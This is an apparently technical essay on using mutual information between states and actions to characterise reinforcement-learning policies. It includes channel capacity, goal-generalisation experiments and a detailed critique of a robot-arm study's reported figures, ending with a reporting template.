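Inferring an agent's goal from its policy's mutual information is no safer. In the stripped-down game, the agent that follows the coin has mutual information of 0, 0.081 or 1 bit depending on the levels, while its goal stays the same. An agent whose only goal is to reach an exit may have high mutual information because it needs to turn at many points in a maze. Another agent may have an elaborate goal but zero mutual information, because it is waiting for certain conditions to be met.

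### Does training pressure rescue the inference?

The best defence of the inference is that training acts only on the states an agent visits, so any pressure towards simplicity must apply there. Wu and Sims's MI-SARSA algorithm, for example, penalises the agent for using information at every decision. Training would not have led the agent to distinguish between states if doing so never earned any reward. On this view, the average over visited states is the right quantity to use, because training reduced it.

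A mutual information figure from training supports a claim about how training shaped behaviour in familiar states. It can also predict which of two policies a penalty favours if they differ in those states. If the coin is on the left in 1% of levels and worth 10 points, always going right gives up an average of 0.1 points per level, while following the coin uses 0.081 bits. A penalty above about 1.24 points per bit therefore favours always going right, which encourages the agent to ignore the coin.

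If the coin is never on the left, however, both policies have zero bits of mutual information and the penalty can't favour either. Moving right may still be easier for a neural network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitute goals that depend on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards, but I(S;A) doesn't measure that kind of simplicity.

The penalty also doesn't necessarily simplify behaviour in unvisited states. MI-SARSA keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, and every entry starts at zero, so the agent chooses the four directions with equal probability in a grid square it has never visited, however strong the penalty. If it goes right 85% of the time elsewhere and in each other direction 5% of the time, its divergence in the unvisited square is 1.30 bits. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so a penalty may also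 simplify its behaviour in states it hasn't visited, but the extent depends on the network.

Wu and Sims found that a stronger penalty reduced the loss of reward after hazards moved. Their experiments didn't test behaviour in unfamiliar states, though, so the result gives the defence less support than it seems to. The agent's state was only its location, and the new maps used the same grid, so moving the hazards changed the consequences of actions in familiar states. The agents with a strong penalty also earned less to begin with, so they had less reward to lose.

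The idea that agents don't develop unrewarded distinctions has more direct evidence against it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, in one or two stages of training. The object never varied during a stage, so its identity had zero mutual information with the action. They then had the agents choose between two objects, across 276 different pairs. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

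Goals from the first stage of training continued to affect choices after the second. Two agents with the same final training goal could therefore have different preferences later, and no measurement from the final stage would show the difference. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Such preferences can be consistent but hard to predict from a general rule about which feature is simpler.

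### Channel capacity

One way to avoid depending on the training distribution is to take the largest mutual information that the policy could have under any distribution over states. This is the policy's channel capacity:

C(π) = maxₚ I(S;A)

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, recommend using capacity to measure how strongly a cause could affect an outcome. They imagine a city with very few smokers where smoking always leads to lung cancer. Smoking has little factual influence on cancer in that city, but its potential influence is very high. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) makes the same distinction, using mutual information to measure factual influence and capacity to measure potential influence.

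Capacity also has a min-max form:

C(π) = min_q maxₛ D(π(·|s)‖q)

For any fixed q, I(S;A) is at most the average divergence from q, which is at most the largest divergence in any state. The largest divergence therefore bounds the mutual information from above under every state distribution, and the best choice of q makes this bound equal to the capacity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), which credits the result to Gallager and Ryabko, describes capacity as a kind of radius. The best q is the centre, and the capacity is the distance to the state whose action probabilities are furthest away.

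The two forms can also be used to check a calculation. The two-state policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.2 has a mutual information of 0.397 bits when the states are equally common, and the larger of its states' divergences from m is 0.422 bits. Its capacity must lie between these values. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm narrows the gap by multiplying each state's weight by 2 to the power of its divergence and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. It then computes a new m and repeats. It converges on a capacity of 0.398 bits, with state 1 making up about 52% of decisions.

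A deterministic policy's capacity is log₂ k bits, where k is the number of actions it uses. The mutual information reaches this maximum when the policy visits one state for each action, all equally often. Capacity therefore distinguishes deterministic policies only by the number of actions they use. A policy that goes right in one state out of a million and left in the rest has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a policy that goes left in half of the states and right in the other half.

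Capacity also depends on which states count as possible. A network that plays a video game will produce action probabilities even for a screen of random pixels, and a single strange response to such a screen can raise the capacity. With continuous states, capacity can be infinite unless the analyst limits the inputs. Gao and colleagues limit the average squared size of the input and set that limit from the observed data, so their capacity still depends on the observed distribution.

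Giving every state equal weight is simpler, but the result depends on how the analyst lists the states. If state 1 of the two-state policy appears twice in the list under different names, the mutual information falls from 0.397 to 0.365 bits, while the capacity stays the same. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues argue in *Measuring causal specificity* that the specificity of a cause, meaning how finely it controls its effect, isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states.

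### Reference distributions, varied tests and ranges

A fixed reference distribution can include states that were absent from training. Another option is to report the range of mutual information over all the distributions that seem plausible after deployment. The table compares both with capacity for four policies in the stripped-down game. The reference distribution puts the coin on the left in half of the levels, and the range covers distributions that put it there in 0% to 10% of levels. Capacity treats every possible screen as a state.

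| Policy | Training, bits | Reference, bits | Range, bits | Capacity, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the coin | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.469 | 1 |
| Follows the coin, with 10% errors | 0 | 0.531 | 0 to 0.211 | 0.531 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes right, except on one garbled screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last policy has the same capacity as the one that follows the coin, and a higher capacity than the one that follows it with errors. The reference distribution and the range both distinguish the policies that respond to the coin from those that don't, but only because the analyst thought to include levels with the coin on the left.

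A reference distribution is easier to use for comparing many policies, because it gives one value for each. A range is more informative about a single policy whose future environment is uncertain. It takes little extra work if the analyst can describe the plausible distributions as mixtures of a few extreme cases. Mutual information is concave in the state distribution, so its lowest value always occurs at one of those extremes, while its highest may lie between them. If the coin could be on the left in 10% to 90% of levels, the mutual information for the agent that follows it ranges from 0.469 bits at either extreme to 1 bit at 50%.

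Deliberately varied test states are more useful than either for a claim about a particular goal, because they can separate variables that went together in training. The analyst varies the coin's position independently of the wall's and computes how much information the coin gives about the action once the rest of the screen is known. Results for individual states are worth reporting as well as the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and mapped the average reward for each position. Mice trained with more distinguishing levels or a more advanced method found the cheese in a larger part of the maze.

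## Checking a published figure: a robot arm trained to reach

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) report that I(S;A) rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits as a simulated robot arm learned to reach for targets. They interpret the rise as increasingly selective attention to the parts of the state that matter for the task. Whether the figures support this interpretation depends on each of the choices discussed so far.

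The arm is a simulated Franka Emika Panda, and the task comes from panda-gym, a free set of robot tasks. At every step the agent commands a small movement of the gripper along three axes. An episode ends when the gripper comes within 0.1 units of a randomly placed target, or after 500 steps. The agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that repeatedly collects experience with the current policy and adjusts the policy slightly.

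Training lasted 200,000 steps. Reid and colleagues divided each of three state dimensions into 10 bins and each of three action dimensions into 7, giving 1,000 possible states and 343 possible actions. Every 5,000 steps, they recomputed the figures from all the data collected since training began.

| Quantity, bits | First 5,000 steps | All 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy H(S) | 3.39 | 4.44 |
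| Action entropy H(A) | 8.37 | 6.68 |
| I(S;A) | 0.84 | 2.83 |
| Remaining uncertainty H(A\|S), by subtraction | 7.53 | 3.85 |

Meanwhile, the average episode shortened from about 450 steps to about 4, so the arm learned the task. These figures come from one training run, and three other runs showed the same qualitative patterns.

### What the state is

Reid and colleagues describe the state as the vector from the gripper to the target in their methods, but as the gripper's own cell in a three-dimensional grid in their results. Suppose the gripper always starts in the middle, the target is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent moves towards the target. For the first decision, the vector has 1 bit of mutual information with the direction of movement, while the gripper's position has zero because it is always the same.

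The agent observes more than either variable. Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues (2021) report that the observation in *panda-gym* contains the gripper's position and speed, the target position and the position achieved so far. Both candidate states can be calculated from these numbers, so neither can carry more information about the action than the full observation does. The vector is the better choice for this task because the correct action depends on where the target is relative to the gripper.

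The task settings are also unclear. In Gallouédec and colleagues' published version, targets lie in a cube 30 cm wide, the tolerance is 5 cm and an episode has 50 steps. Reid and colleagues describe a workspace 1 metre wide, a tolerance of 10 cm and 500 steps per episode. They may have changed the task, but in a later test the trained arm occupied only about 27 of the 1,000 state cells, the equivalent of three bins in each direction. That would fit a 30 cm cube with 10 cm bins better than targets spread over a metre. Reid and colleagues don't give the bin edges, which would settle the question.

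### What the bins and the action noise fix

With 343 actions, I(S;A) can't exceed 8.42 bits, and the final state entropy sets a tighter limit of 4.44 bits. PPO draws each command from a normal distribution, so the exact mutual information would usually be finite. The binned value still depends on the number of bins.

It also depends on how the analyst treats extreme commands. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes a standard version of PPO that clips each command to the allowed range but stores the unclipped one. The noise in the commands starts with a standard deviation of 1, so if the allowed range is −1 to 1, nearly a third of the initial commands on each axis fall outside it. Reid and colleagues don't report whether they binned the clipped or unclipped commands.

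In this version of PPO, training adjusts the noise's standard deviation, which is the same in every state. Shrinking noise alone could therefore account for much of the rise. Suppose that on each of three independent axes, the average command varies across states as much as the noise does. If both are normally distributed and nothing is binned, halving the noise's standard deviation raises the mutual information from 1.5 to 3.48 bits, almost the same increase as in the study. Shrinking the noise does change the policy, but it isn't selective attention. A record of the noise during training would show how much it contributed.

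Reid and colleagues also call the final policy nearly deterministic. The 3.85 bits of remaining uncertainty correspond to choosing among about 14 equally likely actions. Some of this uncertainty may come from differences within the state cells or from older data, but the published figures don't show a nearly deterministic policy.

### The first value may be sampling error

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the formula used earlier for how much estimates from counts exceed the true value on average. With 27 states, 343 actions and 5,000 decisions, the formula gives an average excess of 1.28 bits, more than the reported 0.84 bits.

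However, the formula isn't accurate here, because it requires every possible state-action combination to occur many times (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015, *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*), and 5,000 decisions can't cover 9,261 combinations even once. A direct calculation is safer. Suppose an agent ignores its state and uses all 343 actions equally often. On each axis, it spends 72% of its time in the middle bin and 14% in each neighbouring one, which reproduces the reported state entropy. The expected estimate of the mutual information from 5,000 decisions is about 0.86 bits, although the true value is zero.

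The arm may therefore have started with almost no mutual information between state and action. By the end, with 200,000 decisions, the excess is below 0.1 bits for up to 80 visited cells. The true rise in the pooled figure could be closer to 2.8 bits than to 2. If the starting value is mostly error, the 238% growth that Reid and colleagues report has little meaning.

### How much of the rise belongs to the policy

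The final figure of 2.83 bits covers every decision since training began, so it doesn't describe the final policy. Reid and colleagues used Stable-Baselines3, and the training settings they list match the defaults in its documentation, *PPO*. By default, a single simulated arm collects 2,048 steps between updates, so 200,000 steps would come from about 98 successive policies.

A cumulative figure can keep rising after learning stops. Suppose an agent faces eight equally common states and has eight actions. It acts at random for 50,000 steps, then switches to a fixed policy with a different action for each state. The fixed policy has 3 bits of mutual information, but the cumulative figure is 0.78 bits after 100,000 steps and 1.63 after 200,000, because the random decisions make up a shrinking share of the data. In the robot study, performance levelled off after about 75,000 steps, but I(S;A)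 still rose from about 2.5 to 2.83 bits. The shrinking share of early data could explain this rise even if the policy had stopped changing.

The visited states changed too. With 450-step episodes, the first 5,000 steps include about 11 targets, and 0.2% of decisions are the first in an episode. With 3.9-step episodes, they include nearly 1,300 targets, and about 26% of decisions are the first in an episode.

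Still, the change in which states the agent visits can't have produced the rise alone. In the PPO version that ICLR Blog Track describes, the last layer of the policy network starts with very small weights. An untrained agent therefore draws its commands from nearly the same distribution in every state, and its mutual information is close to zero whichever states it visits. The policy had to change for the pooled figure to reach 2.83 bits, but the size of the rise also depends on the states over which the trained policy is averaged. The published data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

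A table of mutual information for each policy on each state distribution is still needed. Reid and colleagues could save the policy every 5,000 steps and measure the mutual information of all 40 saved policies on one fixed set of states, such as an equal mixture of states from early, middle and late training. PPO provides the mean and standard deviation of every command, so they could calculate the probability of each action bin directly instead of counting actions. Any rise in mutual information across the 40 policies would then come only from changes in the policy.

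All these values are in bits per decision. Multiplying them by episode length gives about 376 bits per episode at the start (0.84 × 450) and 11 bits at the end (2.83 × 3.9). Sampling error and pooling make these totals rough, but they fall steeply while the published figure more than triples.

### The frozen-policy test

After training, Reid and colleagues froze the policy and ran it for another 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to either the commands (to imitate a faulty motor) or the observations (to imitate a faulty sensor). They computed each figure over the latest 2,000 steps. S′ is the state at the next step.

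| Change after the noise began, bits | Action noise | Observation noise |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;A) | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| I(A;S′) | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| I(S,A;S′) | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| I(S;S′) | −0.80 | −1.83 |

This design rules out learning as an explanation, but the change in I(S;A) still depends on which variables the program recorded. In a one-axis example, the gripper's true displacement from the target is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent commands a movement equal to its reading of the displacement, plus its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The next table shows the effect of adding a fault with the study's variance of 0.1 while the policy and the true displacements stay the same.

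| Fault | State recorded | Action recorded | I(S;A), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True displacement | Command | 1.16 |
| Observation noise | True displacement | Command | 0.22 |
| Observation noise | Corrupted reading | Command | 1.95 |
| Action noise | True displacement | Command before the added noise | 1.16 |
| Action noise | True displacement | Movement after the added noise | 0.22 |

Observation noise lowers the mutual information if the state is the true displacement, because the noise hides the displacement from the agent. If the state is the corrupted reading, the mutual information rises, because the agent responds to each reading exactly as it did without noise and the readings are more spread out. Bins and limits on the commands would reduce this rise.

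The noise in the study had a standard deviation of 0.32, three times the distance at which the arm counts as having reached its target. A fall of only 0.058 bits is hard to explain if S was the true state, so Reid and colleagues more likely used the corrupted reading. The large drop in I(S;S′) fits this, since fresh noise at every step makes successive readings less alike. The small fall would then show that the agent still responded to its sensor, but not that its actions still suited the real position of the target. Similarly, the change of +0.003 bits under action noise suggests that they recorded the commands before adding the noise.

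Sensor noise can change which states the arm visits even when the policy is frozen. The arm may miss the target and hover around it, which adds decisions at short distances. If this halved the spread of displacements in the example, I(S;A) for commands before the added noise would fall from 1.16 to 0.5 bits. If the noise instead moved the arm further away and doubled the spread, I(S;A) would rise to 2.04 bits. A value near zero in the study could therefore reflect two opposite effects. Running the frozen policy on one saved set of true states, with and without sensor noise, would prevent changes in the visited states from affecting the comparison.

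The changes in I(S;A) are also small compared with possible sampling error. Ince and colleagues show that the excess in the estimate depends on how many different actions can occur in each state. With 27 states and 2,000 decisions, five fewer possible actions per state would lower the expected estimate by 0.049 bits if the total number of actions in use stayed the same, which is most of the reported fall of 0.058 bits. Repeated runs would show whether either change differs reliably from zero.

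### Where the paper's figures disagree

Reid and colleagues write in their introduction that I(S;A) rose from 29.8% to 37.3% of state entropy, but in their discussion they give 24.7% to 63.8%. Only the second pair matches their table (0.836/3.385 and 2.83/4.439). They also take the 63.8% to mean that the state reveals almost two-thirds of the agent's choice of action. To measure that, they should have divided by the action entropy, which gives 42%.

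The frozen-policy results have a larger conflict. A figure caption describes mutual information collapsing to below 1 bit under observation noise, and the abstract reports pronounced drops in state-action coupling. But the discussion reports that I(S;A) fell by just 0.058 bits. If it started near 2.83 bits, that fall would leave it well above 1 bit. The caption may refer mainly to other curves, or the starting value, which the text doesn't give, may have been much lower. The same caption describes a drop in every mutual-information term under action noise, while the discussion reports a tiny rise in I(S;A).

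Reid and colleagues put the peak in I(S,A;S′) at about 80,000 steps in one passage and about 20,000 in another. Their program may also have recorded the ends of episodes incorrectly. H(S) and H(S′) agree to three decimal places at the start, the peak and the end of training. In a successful episode, the last S′ is a position at the target, where the agent never acts. With four-step episodes, about a quarter of next states should be such positions, so the entropies should normally differ. They would agree if the program recorded the start of the next episode as the last S′. Since targets are random, shorter episodes would then make S′ harder to predict, whatever the agent had learned. This could explain part of the fall in I(S,A;S′) from 3.46 to 1.93 bits, which Reid and colleagues attribute to specialization.

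### What the study supports

The training data support the claim that the pooled relationship between this arm's binned states and actions became much stronger as it learned to reach. They don't show how much information the final policy uses, or that the agent learned to ignore irrelevant parts of the state.

A monitor for detecting faults doesn't need to separate changes in the policy from changes in the states visited, because an unusual change in either may be worth an alarm. In this experiment, I(S;S′) was the most sensitive measure and I(S;A) the least. The size of the drop isn't enough to locate the fault, though, because a severe motor fault could look like a mild sensor fault. Raising the variance of the action noise to 1.0 increased the drop in I(S;S′) from 0.80 to 1.32 bits, closer to the 1.83 bits for the weaker observation noise.

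The same group tested fault detection more thoroughly in *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026). They froze 21 agents that controlled a simulated running robot and gave each one eight kinds of disturbance, for 168 trials. Their monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances, against 44.0% for a monitor based on reward. Their monitor's main measure was I(S,A;S′) divided by the sum of the entropies H(S), H(A) and H(S′), and it didn't use I(S;A).

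The 89.3% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which Hafez and colleagues didn't measure separately. A trial counted as a detection if any of four measures moved more than three standard deviations from its baseline in any later window. The 36,000 steps after each disturbance contain 120 separate windows of 300 steps. If the measures fluctuated normally and independently, at least one would cross the threshold in about 73% of trials with no disturbance. A single measure would do so in 28%. It is fairer to compare single measures, which detected 69% to 73% of disturbances, with reward, which detected 44% under the same rule.

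In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that I(S;A) itself can help predict failures in robots that follow written instructions. They tested several models in simulated and real tasks. A simple classifier given only I(S;A) had an average balanced accuracy of 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Action entropy alone reached 0.75. Yang and colleagues left I(S;A) out of their final detector because it was almost perfectly correlated with another measure they kept. Their states and actions were compressed signals from inside the robot's neural network, so their result supports I(S;A) as a warning sign but is weak evidence about the values in the arm study.

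### A reporting template

The template below lists what a reader needs to reproduce a figure or compare it with another. The action-noise entry, for example, would show that the arm's 2.83 bits can't be compared directly with the values in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* for agents without noise, because those values are binned action entropies. The last column fills in the template for the arm's training result.

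| Item | What to report | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State variable | The exact quantity, and whether it includes sensor noise | Vector to the target or grid position: **unclear** |
| Action variable | Command or actual movement, before or after clipping | Movement command on three axes; clipping **missing** |
| Resolution | Number of bins and their edges in physical units | 10 per state dimension, 7 per action dimension; edges **missing** |
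| Action noise | Standard deviation for each action, and whether the noise was on | **Missing** |
| Policy | One saved policy, or the training steps pooled | All policies from 200,000 steps, pooled |
| Distribution over states | Whose visits, which starts, any discounting, and the treatment of terminal states | The agent's own visits, undiscounted; terminal states **unclear** |
| Sample | Decisions, episodes and runs, with any correction for sampling error | 5,000 to 200,000 decisions from one of four runs; number of episodes **missing**; no correction reported |
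| Unit | Bits per decision or per episode | Bits per decision |
| Value on the policy's own visits | I(S;A) for the saved policy, with its spread across runs | 2.83 bits for the pooled data; final policy alone and spread **missing** |
| Value on a shared reference distribution | I(S;A) for every policy compared, on the same states | **Missing** |
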